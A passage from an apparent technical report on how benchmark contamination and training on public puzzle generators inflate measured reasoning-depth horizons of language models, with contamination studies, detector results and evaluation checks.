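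Deveci and Ataman are more sceptical. They note that models with high scores on one test often do worse when a harder test of the same kind comes out, and they question whether the earlier scores reflected general reasoning ability. But they recognise that the drop could come from the new test's greater difficulty or from contamination of the old one, and overall scores can't distinguish the two.

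Depth labels can help explain why a model scores lower on a new test, if that test also covers the old depths. Suppose a model scores 99% at depth 5 on the old test. If it does equally well on fresh depth-5 problems in the new test and only starts failing at depth 15, greater difficulty explains the drop. If it struggles at depth 5, and the steps in the two tests are similarly difficult, the old score probably relied on leaked items, familiar wording or a shortcut. The near-perfect scores on ProLong's shallow problems are some evidence that current models have mastered shallow deduction.

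## Testing for leaked test items and close equivalents

A near-perfect score at depth 5 is evidence of mastery only if the model worked the answers out. Its training data may have included exact or semantic duplicates of the test items. It may also have trained on the task format, meaning many other problems with the same layout and types of rule. Nwadike and colleagues consider leaked items the more severe problem, because the test may then measure memory instead of reasoning.

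### How recalled answers bend the curve

Suppose a model recalls the answers to a share *c* of the items at every depth and works out the rest with per-step reliability *p*. Its accuracy is then

$$\text{accuracy}(d) = c + (1-c)\,p^{d}$$

and the depth at which this crosses 50% is

$$H = \frac{\ln\frac{0.5-c}{1-c}}{\ln p}$$

The table shows what this does to a model with a *p* of 0.9.

| Share of items recalled | Accuracy at depth 5 | Accuracy at depth 20 | Apparent horizon | Multiple of true horizon |
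|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 12% | 6.6 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 63% | 21% | 7.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 67% | 30% | 9.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 71% | 39% | 11.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.4 | 75% | 47% | 17.0 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 56% | none | – |

If the model recalls half the items or more, its accuracy never falls below 50%, so it has no horizon. The same holds for true/false tests, because recalling the same share of items moves the 75% crossing to the same depth.

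The multiples in the last column don't depend on *p*. If every model recalled 30% of the items, the whole trend line would move up by 0.85 of a doubling and keep its slope. If only the newer models recalled items, the slope would be too steep. Suppose the true horizon doubles every year, and two models are two years apart. If the newer one recalls 30% of the items and the older one none, the horizon will appear to double about every eight months.

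Recall shows up on a deep enough test because the curve levels off at *c* instead of falling to zero. A model with a *p* of 0.9 should solve almost nothing at depth 50, so a score of 30% there would be suspicious, although a shortcut that works at every depth would produce the same pattern. A test that stops at depth 5 can't reveal recall this way. A model with a *p* of 0.9 and a *c* of 0.3 would score about 71% at that depth, as would a model with a *p* of about 0.935 and no recalled answers.

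Practice on semantic duplicates or on the task format, by contrast, probably makes the model better at this kind of problem. That would raise *p* but leave the curve with its normal shape, so nobody could detect the practice from the curve alone.

### Searching the training data of Olmo 3

Outsiders can't search the training data of most leading models, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its model Olmo 3. Spiesberger and colleagues searched a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining text and all the data from its later training stages, about 260 gigabytes altogether. They looked for duplicates of items from ZebraLogic, MBPP (short Python exercises), CodeForces (competitive programming problems) and MuSR (murder mysteries that a program builds from a logic tree).

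They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then used a language model to check whether the training texts closest to each test item were duplicates, and a stronger model to recheck the ones it flagged. A training problem counted as a duplicate if it was the same task as the test item or a more general one, or if it supplied the key idea for solving it.

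By this standard, the data contained duplicates of every MBPP item and 76% of the CodeForces items. These are probably underestimates, since the researchers did not search most of the pretraining text and the judge missed some duplicates that people had identified. But the standard is generous. In 43% of the MBPP pairs and 63% of the CodeForces pairs that the researchers classified, the problem statements were different and only the algorithm was the same. MBPP is also very basic. One of its exercises is to compute the volume of a sphere, which a large collection of code would very likely do somewhere.

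Shallow deduction questions would easily meet this standard. ProofWriter's depth-5 questions use only 42 combinations of rule types, so a large training set of similar puzzles would probably contain close equivalents of most of the questions. At low depths, there may be little practical difference between training on semantic duplicates and training on the task format.

The search found no duplicates of MuSR, but it found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test puzzles in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. Among puzzles with a grid of 4×4 or larger, at least 70% had a copy. The Olmo team, which had reported a ZebraLogic score for the model, has since fixed the error. Contamination with this pattern would distort a depth test more than the table above suggests, because *c* would grow with depth and inflate scores at the deep end of the curve.

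However, a model doesn't necessarily recall every test item that was copied into its training data. Olmo 3 scored 28.4% on ZebraLogic before reinforcement learning and 32.9% after. If it had memorised all the copied puzzles, it would have scored at least 49.5%. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the 4.5-point rise, though reinforcement learning on other problems could also have contributed. An analyst who finds that half of a test has leaked should therefore treat 0.5 as an upper limit on the share recalled from those copies, rather than put it into the formula as the share itself.

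### Training on duplicates deliberately

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues split three of the tests in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, with worked answers written by Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on the original items from both halves. They also gave it a related control test to see whether any improvement carried over. The table shows accuracy in percent. The starting score for each test is in the column for the unseen half.

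| Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** (control: TrueDetective) | | | |
| None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Semantic duplicates, most altered | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| **ZebraLogic** (control: ARC-Challenge) | | | |
| None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Reworded | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Reworded, clues shuffled, categories replaced | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
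| **MBPP** (control: HumanEval) | | | |
| None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. The model was not trained on duplicates of the unseen items, so it can't have memorised them. It must have learned something about this kind of murder mystery, so the result is better evidence about training on the task format than about leaked items. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because the gain extends to the rest of the same test but not to related tests.

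The evidence that the gains don't extend to other benchmarks is weak, as the researchers acknowledge. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so a modest improvement would hardly have shown up. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, not logic puzzles. HumanEval is a closer match for MBPP because both consist of programming exercises, and the HumanEval score rose by 12 points after training on semantic duplicates of MBPP, which looks like real transfer.

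The researchers also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate training texts closest to each test and found no gain. For MuSR, however, none of those texts resembled a MuSR problem. The comparison rules out an effect of loosely similar text, but it can't separate the effect of duplicates from that of ordinary practice on murder mysteries. Some of the gain from training on duplicates also came from the quality of the worked answers. With answers by the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the model reached about 82% instead of 86% or 87%.

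ZebraLogic is the closest of the three to a deduction test, and its results differed from the others. Exact duplicates raised accuracy, but reworded puzzles made almost no difference, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by more than eight points. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the altered puzzles and their worked answers differed too much from the originals. The result is also hard to interpret because many of the "unseen" puzzles were already in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. Still, it does not support the idea that every semantic duplicate of a logic puzzle will raise a model's score.

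### How much a realistic amount matters

The experiments above used far more duplicates than training data would normally contain. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated from MBPP that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are duplicates of any given item. They then trained three base models on 10,000 examples, of which 9,500 were ordinary and 500 were semantic duplicates of MuSR items, four for each item in the seen half.

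After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the unseen half was higher than after clean training by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. Gains of this size matter for a trend because, if accuracy at some depth rises from 50% to 60%, a geometric curve through that point gives a horizon 36% longer.

But calling this "realistic" is generous, because the rate comes from MBPP, whose exercises are widespread, while the search found no MuSR duplicates. One test also made up 5% of the training mix. Olmo 3 showed no gain on unseen items after five passes, and part of its later advantage arose because the cleanly trained model fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The Qwen results are more convincing, since both Qwen models were already ahead after five passes.

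### What filters remove

Developers usually filter out training texts that share a long run of words or characters with a test item. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters to the duplicates they had found. The most effective, the 50-character match that OpenAI described for GPT-4, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. They also surveyed the filtering reported for nine model releases. Only the Gemini 2.5 release mentioned comparing texts by meaning, and it gave no details.

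At least one developer has since also filtered out paraphrases and translations. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's report on two of its open models, describes a filter that compares each post-training sample with every question in 30 benchmarks and passes the closest matches to a judge. It removed 20,671 samples, or 0.09% of the data. These samples matched 6% of the benchmark questions. That 6% is far below the rates for MBPP and CodeForces, but the tests were different, the standard for a match probably was too, and the filter didn't cover pretraining data.

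### Rewriting the test

Another way to look for contamination is to change the test and see whether scores fall. Much of the early work used GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school maths problems that take two to eight steps. GSM1k is a newly written set in the same style. GSM-Symbolic makes 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K questions, with new names and numbers. The GSM-Symbolic paper reported that 25 models consistently did worse on the new versions, and suggested that this showed limits in their logical reasoning.

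The evidence weakened when Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers on average, and after adjusting for this, half of the remaining changes were no longer significant. A drop in accuracy on a rewritten test is weak evidence of memorization unless the rewritten test is as hard as the original.

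Those models are old, and the test is now largely too easy for newer ones. *Adaptive Coopetition* (2025) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma 3 on GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic and concluded that the models had mostly captured the patterns in both. On planning tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro performed only slightly worse when random strings replaced the ordinary names, which also suggests that the strongest recent models depend little on familiar wording.

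More drastic rewriting makes recall useless but also changes the task. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers". Accuracy fell by 57% on average on MMLU, a public test of general knowledge, and by 50% on a set of university-entrance questions that had never been public. Contamination can't explain the drop on the private questions, so most of the effect probably comes from the awkward new format. Only the larger drop on MMLU hints at leakage, and it could also reflect the tests' different subjects. Models built for reasoning lost the least accuracy. OpenAI's o3-mini dropped 27% on MMLU in English and 16% on the private questions.

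*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) keeps the wording and structure of each GSM8K problem but redefines the arithmetic. In one problem, *a* + *b* might mean the ordinary sum minus 2. This suits a depth test because the number of operations stays the same while the memorised answer becomes wrong. But the model must remember and apply unfamiliar definitions at every step, which could lower *p* even if it had never seen the original problem.

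### A leaked maths test and a misleading result

In 2025, several groups reported that reinforcement learning improved the maths scores of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models even when the rewards were random or wrong. The same training did little for Meta's Llama. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen2.5 had already memorised the answers.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* tested for leaked items by giving each model the first 60% of every problem in MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing 40% word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. Llama 3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released after Qwen2.5, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%, so it very likely trained on MATH-500.

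Wu and colleagues then built an uncontaminated test of random arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps. With the standard chat format, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell gradually as the number of steps increased. Reinforcement learning with correct rewards steadily improved accuracy, while random rewards did not reliably improve it. They concluded that random rewards had helped on MATH-500 by getting the model to recall memorised answers.

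Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, accept that MATH-500 may have leaked but dispute this explanation. They ran the completion test on a set of problems about newly defined operations, and neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama 3.1-8B could complete any of them. Yet random rewards raised Qwen's accuracy on these problems from 27% to 54%, and Llama's from 60% to 69%. They argue that such rewards help when a model can already solve many of the problems in at least some of its attempts, whether or not the test has leaked. Improvement under random rewards is therefore not evidence of contamination, but success on the completion test still is.

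### Why statistical detectors fail on reasoning models

Many detectors rely on a model being more confident about text it has trained on. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten such detectors by training models on half the questions from each of six benchmarks. They measured how often a detector scored a question from the training half higher than one from the other half, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

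Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on leaked questions with worked reasoning. The best detector was right 89% of the time, and a simple one based on the model's confidence was right 75% of the time. After a short round of reinforcement learning on clean questions, the detectors' accuracy fell to 80% and 61%, but the model kept much of its unfair advantage. It scored 45.6% on the benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a model trained on clean data in both stages.

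They traced the effect to clipping, a common reinforcement learning technique that limits how far one update can change the model. When they removed clipping, the simple detector's accuracy barely fell. Including the leaked questions in reinforcement learning made no significant difference to scores, at least in short runs. This fits the small rise in Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score.

Detection was even harder when the leak came at the end of training. Wang and colleagues took finished reasoning models and trained them on test questions with worked reasoning. One model's average score rose from 48% to 60%, yet most detectors did little better than chance. The model had also become more confident about the unseen half of each benchmark, much as Olmo 3 improved on both halves of MuSR. A detector that compares seen and unseen questions can't find a difference if training helps equally with both.

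*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three methods that judge a whole dataset instead of single questions. Across 25 models, only 201 of 335 results were correct. In a trial with about as much data as a typical benchmark, one method, CoDeC, flagged every dataset, including those the model hadn't trained on. Another, LLM Dataset Inference, got 28 of 32 cases right. But it needs unseen problems that closely match the suspect ones, and it can raise false alarms if the match is poor.

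Ordinary benchmarks rarely have such a matching set, but a procedural generator can produce one on demand. That makes LLM Dataset Inference more promising for depth tests than for most others, provided the analyst can see the probability the model assigns to each token. The method remains unproven for models trained with the kind of reinforcement learning Wang and colleagues studied. *LaRA* (2026) proposes looking for traces of such training in the model's internal layers, which requires access to the weights.

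### Checks with open training data

If the training data is public, searching it is better than any statistical test. A search for shared runs of words takes little effort and would find verbatim copies like those of ZebraLogic. An embedding search with a language model as judge can find reworded items, and its results are more useful if people check a sample of the judge's decisions.

Deduction puzzles allow a stricter comparison. An analyst can translate each puzzle into its facts and rules, replace the names and properties with neutral symbols, and look for puzzles with the same structure. This would catch a puzzle about a person that had been reworded to be about robots. Puzzles with a depth of one or two have so few possible structures that many will match by chance, but a matching twelve-step puzzle with the same distractors would be hard to explain that way.

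The analyst should count duplicates separately at each depth, as the ZebraLogic copies show, and can then remove them and recalculate the horizon. Wang and colleagues urge developers to publicly release checkpoints from different stages of training. Analysts could also use these to check whether scores on the copied items jumped at a particular stage.

### Checks with closed training data

For a closed model, the most useful check is to compare its accuracy on the published items with its accuracy on fresh ones from the same generator, at the same depth and with the same thinking budget. If the model recalls a share *c* of the old items and solves the rest as well as it solves fresh ones, then

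$$c = \frac{A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{fresh}}}{1 - A_{\text{fresh}}}$$

where *A* is accuracy. Deep problems are best for this, because a model that can already solve a problem gains nothing by remembering the answer. With a *p* of 0.9 and a *c* of 0.3, the gap between old and fresh items is about 6 points at depth 2 and 26 points at depth 20. By the sample-size formula from the previous section, detecting it takes about 650 problems of each kind at depth 2 but only about 40 at depth 20.

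The completion test is a useful addition because RuleTaker's generator chose its facts and rules at random, so a model that can write out the second half of a theory word for word has almost certainly seen it. Failing the test is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen the theory, because it may have learned from a paraphrase, or its developer may have trained it not to recite. The analyst should also run the test on newly generated theories to see how often a model completes one by luck.

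A control test can show whether an improvement is specific to one benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend using a control on which the model already scores well above chance, though their own control for MuSR didn't meet this condition. For a deduction test, a suitable control might be a set of problems with the same rules and depths, produced by an independently written generator.

If old and fresh items give the same curve, large-scale recall is unlikely. But the model may still have been trained on thousands of other problems from the same generator, which would raise its accuracy on old and fresh items alike. The horizon should come from the fresh items whether or not the curves match.

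## Finding out whether a model was trained on the puzzle generator

Fresh problems from a generator rule out recalled answers, but a model may still have trained on similar problems from the same generator. RoBERTa, for example, got near-perfect scores on RuleTaker after training on other questions from the same program. A stricter standard for a held-out test is that training never used the test's generator at all. This is hard to guarantee when the generator is public, because anyone can use it to make training data.

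A model may have already solved 50,000 puzzles with the same rules, sentence patterns and distractors as a test, even if it has never seen the test's individual items. People who build generators sometimes overlook this. Stojanovski and colleagues write that Reasoning Gym "eliminates memorization concerns" because no two of its problems are identical. Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, call their collection "immune to benchmark contamination". Both claims are reasonable only for individual items.

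### How a generator becomes training data

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the generator produces a problem and the model attempts it several times, often eight. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not, so nobody has to write out a solution or grade the reasoning. The training algorithm then makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely.

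GRPO, a widely used algorithm of this type, scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Developers therefore want problems that the model solves only some of the time, and a generator with a difficulty setting can keep supplying them. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a model to spell words backwards, starting with three letters and adding more whenever its success rate passed 70%. *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) runs the generator during training and chooses the settings based on the model's results. Its program favours settings whose problems the model has solved at least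 once but often fails, and makes small random changes to them to find harder ones. On one task, this method reached 71.8%, compared with 33.3% for the baseline methods.

Faro and colleagues tested their models on difficulty settings not used in training. This is a stricter test than using new problems at settings the models were trained on, but the problems still come from the same program. It also means that even a public generator's hardest published setting will soon fall within the range used for training.

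### Which models have trained on which collections

*Reasoning Core* has 28 generators, far fewer than Reasoning Gym, but each produces a wider range of problems. Its planning generator, for example, creates new rules for each problem, while Reasoning Gym offers puzzles with fixed rules, such as Sokoban. Lacombe and colleagues have released 10 million examples for pretraining and another million for later stages of training. They report no reinforcement learning results, though their generators can supply the rewards for it.

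*SynLogic* (2025) has 35 tasks, and its hard version is set near the limit of what DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini could solve. It generates the puzzles for 33 of the tasks. Its zebra puzzles come from existing data credited to Lin and colleagues, presumably ZebraLogic or an early version of it. Enigmata has 36 types of puzzle, 30 of them with adjustable difficulty. Logic-RL, an early project, used Knights and Knaves, in which the solver must work out who always tells the truth and who always lies. *RLVE* (2025) has 400 environments, many of them adapted from programming contests, which the model must solve without running any code.

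Some developers say in their model reports which collections they used for training. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes about 53,000 training problems from 41 logic tasks, made with the SynLogic framework. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), from Prime Intellect, lists 11,600 problems from 29 logic tasks, with problems and answer checkers adapted from SynLogic. Prime Intellect packages each environment as a module that can run training or evaluation with the same code. A SynLogic score for either model would therefore mostly measure how well the training worked.

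Other cases are harder to spot. Olmo 3 was accidentally trained on copies of ZebraLogic puzzles. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia's report on a predecessor of the models in the previous section, describes seven synthetic tasks whose worked solutions chain rule-based steps through a long text. These tasks give practice in chaining steps, but a search for the names of puzzle collections would miss them. A report can settle the question for a generator by naming it, but not finding a generator in a report is only weak evidence that the developer avoided it.

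Developers can also write their own generator to imitate a test. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) pairs a small language model with the solver Z3 and trains it on zebra puzzles from a generator called GeneralZebra. An early version lacked 11 types of clue that make up about 35% of the clues in ZebraLogic. The researchers added them, and accuracy on ZebraLogic rose over successive versions, although other changes to the training may also have contributed. A search of such training data for duplicates of ZebraLogic items might find nothing, even though the researchers used the test to guide the data's design.

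New types of puzzle are also getting easier to create. In *Scaling the Scaling Logic*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write new generators and answer checkers, while other agents tried to solve the resulting problems from the text alone. Two rounds increased the number of puzzle families from 400 to 953. So a type of puzzle that no model had been trained on when a test came out may be common in training data a year later.

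### ScaleLogic: the price of extra depth

In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much training a model needs to reach a given depth on puzzles from a known generator. Their generator, ScaleLogic, controls depth separately from the richness of the logic. Each puzzle gives the model a list of facts and rules, and the model must pick the one statement out of four that follows from them.

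ScaleLogic builds each problem backwards. It starts with four conclusions, adds a rule that would establish each one, then adds rules that would establish the conditions of those rules, and continues until it reaches the chosen depth. The conditions that still have no supporting rule become given facts. Each new condition uses a property that appears nowhere else, so every conclusion has only one derivation. The generator then breaks three of the four proofs by deleting a fact or rule or, in the richer settings, reversing part of one. The wrong options therefore have nearly complete proofs, so a model can't reject them with a superficial check.

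Wang and colleagues checked 1,000 problems from each configuration with Z3, which confirmed all the answers. The properties are random five-letter strings, and the generator shuffles both the facts and the options. This design avoids most of the shortcuts that weaken other depth labels, but a solver could still combine two rules into one, or reach the answer by finding where the other three proofs break.

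The simplest of the five settings has only if-then rules. The other four add "and", "not", "or" and rules about everyone, one at a time and in that order. For each setting and each target depth *D*, Wang and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B on problems of depths 1 to *D*. They counted the training steps, *T*, that each copy needed to get 90% of 1,000 new problems right. The new problems appear to cover the same mix of depths, so accuracy at depth *D* was probably below 90%.

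In every setting, the results closely follow a power law:

$$T = a\,D^{\gamma}$$

Doubling the depth therefore multiplies the number of training steps by 2 to the power γ. Deeper problems also have longer texts, so the amount of computation rises faster than the number of steps. The table gives both.

| Logic | Exponent γ | Steps to double the depth | Computation to double the depth | Deepest training level |
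|---|---|---|---|---|
| If-then rules only | 1.05 | ×2.1 | ×2.7 | 96 |
| Adding "and" | 1.67 | ×3.2 | ×4.8 | 28 |
| Adding "not" | 1.77 | ×3.4 | ×4.8 | 28 |
| Adding "or" | 2.11 | ×4.3 | ×6.1 | 20 |
| Adding rules about everyone | 2.60 | ×6.1 | ×8.7 | 14 |

So training on a known generator can increase the depth a model reaches, and it takes modest compute. With if-then rules alone, a model reached the 90% target for depth 96 in 80 training steps. In the richest setting, depth 8 took 98 steps and depth 14 took 414, or about 850,000 attempts at problems. Wang and colleagues did most of this training on a single machine with eight GPUs.

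A developer with ten times the training budget could reach 9 times the depth in the simplest setting and 2.4 times the depth in the richest. If developers doubled this kind of training every year, the depth their models reached on the generator would double every γ years, which is 1.05 to 2.6 years. A plot of that depth against release date would look just like a trend in reasoning depth.

The exponents vary with the training order and the model. Starting with shallow problems and gradually adding deeper ones reduced the exponent from 1.70 to 1.33 in the setting with "and", and from 2.60 to 2.30 in the setting with the richest logic. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, had slightly lower exponents in every setting. Each fit uses only a few depths, mostly with one training run per depth, and Wang and colleagues caution against assuming that the power law continues far beyond them. The finding that richer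 logic makes depth harder to learn is better supported. It also held for a model from another developer, Mistral, in the three settings they tried.

Training also improved accuracy at depths greater than those used in training, up to a point. In the richest setting, copies trained to depths 12 and 14 fell to the level of guessing at about three times their training depth. At depth 28, one trained copy of Qwen3-4B still scored 40%, where guessing gives 25%. Wang and colleagues also tested six much larger models without this training, and only Qwen3.5-397B, with about a hundred times as many parameters, did as well. They gave the larger models just 30 problems per depth, so the match is rough. Even so, a depth test built on ScaleLogic would have scored the two models about the same because the smaller one had received a few hundred steps of this training.

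### What carries over to other tests

A model that learned only to solve ScaleLogic puzzles should not improve on other tests, so Wang and colleagues checked eight mathematics and science benchmarks. After training in the richest setting to depth 14, Qwen3-4B's average score rose from 49.39% to 60.05%. Training with if-then rules alone raised it to only about 52%, even at depth 96, though adding depth took the least training in that setting.

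Recall of leaked answers is unlikely to explain these gains. Qwen2.5 had very likely memorised MATH-500, one of the eight benchmarks, so some of the gains could come from recall. But most of the other benchmarks improved too, and when Wang and colleagues repeated the training with random rewards, the average fell by 1.3 points.

In a second, more informative control, Wang and colleagues trained the same model to imitate correct proofs of the same problems (supervised fine-tuning) instead of rewarding correct answers. The table compares the two methods, in percentages, after training to depth 8 in the richest setting.

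| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitating proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ScaleLogic problems | 34.4 | 90.3 | 97.3 |
| Average of eight other benchmarks | 49.4 | 55.7 | 24.1 |
| ZebraLogic, multiple choice | 64.7 | 75.1 | 4.1 |
| Logical deduction (from BIG-Bench Hard) | 84.6 | 93.4 | 35.9 |

The model with the best ScaleLogic score did worst on everything else. It may have lost somewhat less reasoning ability than you would infer from those other scores. It got 9% on GPQA-Diamond, a four-option science test where guessing would get 25%, so it must often have failed to give an answer in the required form. Still, a depth curve on fresh ScaleLogic problems would rank it above the model that had gained a more general skill.

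In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) got more uneven results from puzzle training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on Knights and Knaves, on grid puzzles from a collection called Logic Puzzle Baron, or on both. They then tested it on new Knights and Knaves problems, ZebraLogic, MATH-500 and Countdown, where the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. The table shows accuracy in percent for the instruction-tuned version of the model.

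| Training puzzles | Knights and Knaves | ZebraLogic | Countdown | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 31.5 | 24.4 | 69.0 |
| Knights and Knaves | 99.1 | 17.9 | 34.0 | 73.2 |
| Logic Puzzle Baron | 14.0 | 36.2 | 2.5 | 69.4 |
| Both | 83.3 | 36.6 | 30.3 | 72.4 |

Training on Knights and Knaves raised the model's score on those puzzles from near zero to near perfect, but its ZebraLogic score fell by nearly half. Training on grid puzzles slightly improved its score on ZebraLogic, whose puzzles are similar, but left it almost unable to do Countdown. Li and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the grid puzzles' fixed format, since its Countdown score rose at first and then fell. Adding Knights and Knaves to the training prevented this drop.

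The base model, which had no instruction tuning, improved its ZebraLogic score from 0.3% to 30.7% after Knights and Knaves training, and to 31.2% after training on programming problems alone. The model had therefore probably just learned to give answers in a form that the checker could read. Any large gain from a score near zero warrants similar caution.

Reasoning Gym's transfer results are mostly positive but also need careful interpretation. The paper reports that training on logic tasks raised a small Qwen2.5 model's accuracy on graph problems from 19.8% to 28.9% but slightly lowered its accuracy on games. Training on mathematical tasks raised the same model's score on the MATH benchmark by 9.7 points, but a similar Llama model gained only 1.1. MATH-500 is a subset of MATH, so Qwen's larger gain may partly reflect leaked problems.

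### A real skill or a familiar generator?

The main evidence for a real skill comes from ScaleLogic's reinforcement learning results. Wang and colleagues checked the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. In 1,768 correct attempts, 94.6% of the asserted statements followed from the given facts, and in 89.4% of the attempts the earlier statements were enough to establish the final answer, so the model was evidently working through the proofs. The gains on ZebraLogic are hard to explain as familiarity with ScaleLogic's templates, because the puzzles look quite different.

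The evidence on the other side is the model that imitated proofs, the drop in ZebraLogic scores after Knights and Knaves training, and the collapse on Countdown. The two studies may have found opposite results on ZebraLogic because they trained their models differently. Li and colleagues trained on 5,400 Knights and Knaves puzzles 25 times each, whereas Wang and colleagues used about 100,000 problems once each and a richer set of rules. The models also differed, so this explanation is only a guess. Liu and colleagues found some evidence that variety matters. They trained one model on Enigmata puzzles and another on an almost equal number of puzzles from new families that their agents had derived from Enigmata. The second scored 5.5 points higher on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

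Both readings are probably partly right, in proportions that depend on the training. The transfer studies can't show how much of a depth horizon carries over, because they report average scores on other tests instead of horizons. If a model went from depth 8 to depth 14 on ScaleLogic and gained ten points on mathematics problems, an analyst would still have to measure its depth on another generator to know whether it had improved there too.

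### Comparing a public generator with a private sibling

The most useful comparison is with a second generator that its makers keep private. It should use the same inference rules and definition of depth as the public one, but different people should write its code, sentence templates and method for adding distractors. If training on the public generator taught a general skill, the model's horizon should rise on both.

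The private sibling doesn't have to be exactly as hard as the public generator, because the comparison uses each generator's growth in horizon, so a constant difference in difficulty cancels out. As an invented example, suppose an older model, released before the public generator existed, has a horizon of 10 on the public generator and 8 on the private one, while a newer model has horizons of 40 and 16. The public horizon has doubled twice and the private one once, so half of the apparent growth, counted in doublings, is specific to the public generator.

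This works only if the difference in difficulty between the two generators is about the same for old and new models, and wording can affect old and new models differently. On planning tasks, replacing ordinary names with random strings lowers scores much less for newer models than for older ones. If the sibling generator used stranger names than the public one, scores could therefore rise faster on the sibling from older to newer models, which could hide the effect of training on the public generator. The two generators should use equally strange language and prompts of similar length.

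The sibling won't stay private forever, because every problem sent to a company's model passes through that company's servers. Its puzzles may also be familiar to the model already if the sibling happens to resemble one of the hundreds of public families. An evaluator can reduce the first risk by drawing new problems for each model, and can publish the code once the sibling is no longer needed so that others can check the results.

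### Changing the rules, the wording or the depth

If writing a second generator is too much work, an evaluator can modify the public one, for example by adding a kind of inference it never uses. ScaleLogic's problems never need proof by contradiction, in which the solver assumes a statement and shows that it leads to an impossibility. A model that has learned to reason about such problems in general should handle a few of these steps, while one that has learned only ScaleLogic's routine may not. New rules make problems harder for every model, so the evaluator should check whether the suspect model's accuracy drops more than that of a model that wasn't trained on the generator but was equally accurate on the original problems.

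The same idea works in reverse if a training generator is known to lack something. A model trained on the early version of GeneralZebra should have done unusually badly on ZebraLogic puzzles with the 11 clue types that version lacked. Breaking down accuracy by rule or clue type needs no extra testing and can reveal such gaps.

Rewording takes less work, but the evaluator needs to change the sentence patterns as well as the names. ScaleLogic already picks new names and properties for every problem, so a model trained on it would have no trouble with another set. A new pattern might turn "If Alice is furry, then Alice is warm" into "Alice can't be furry without being warm". Wang and colleagues added phrases such as "and True" and "or False" to if-then rules, which changes how a problem looks without adding a step. They did this to check their results on how much training the models needed,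 but the same change could also test whether a model is familiar with the generator.

The instructions around a puzzle should stay the same when its wording changes, because an evaluator who changed both couldn't tell which had caused a drop in the score. On the same Knights and Knaves puzzles, Li and colleagues' instruction-tuned model scored 99.1% with the prompt format from its training, 62.7% with Qwen's usual format and 41.6% with a plain one. Its MATH-500 score also fell with Qwen's format, from 73.2% to 1.8%, so the drop on the puzzles isn't a sign that it had merely memorised a way of solving them.

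Testing at depths beyond the training range can also help, if the developer has disclosed that range. ScaleLogic's results suggest that a model trained to depth 14 should be close to guessing by about depth 42. If it still does well there, what it learned extends further beyond the training range than in those experiments. The evaluator must allow enough tokens for the longer reasoning. Wang and colleagues raised the response limit from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens for their deeper tests because the model would otherwise have run out before answering.

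If the range of depths used in training is unknown, a sudden drop in accuracy at some depth is ambiguous, because models that weren't trained on the generator also fail on deep problems. The drop is better evidence of training if it comes at a much greater depth on the public generator than on a modified version or a sibling generator.

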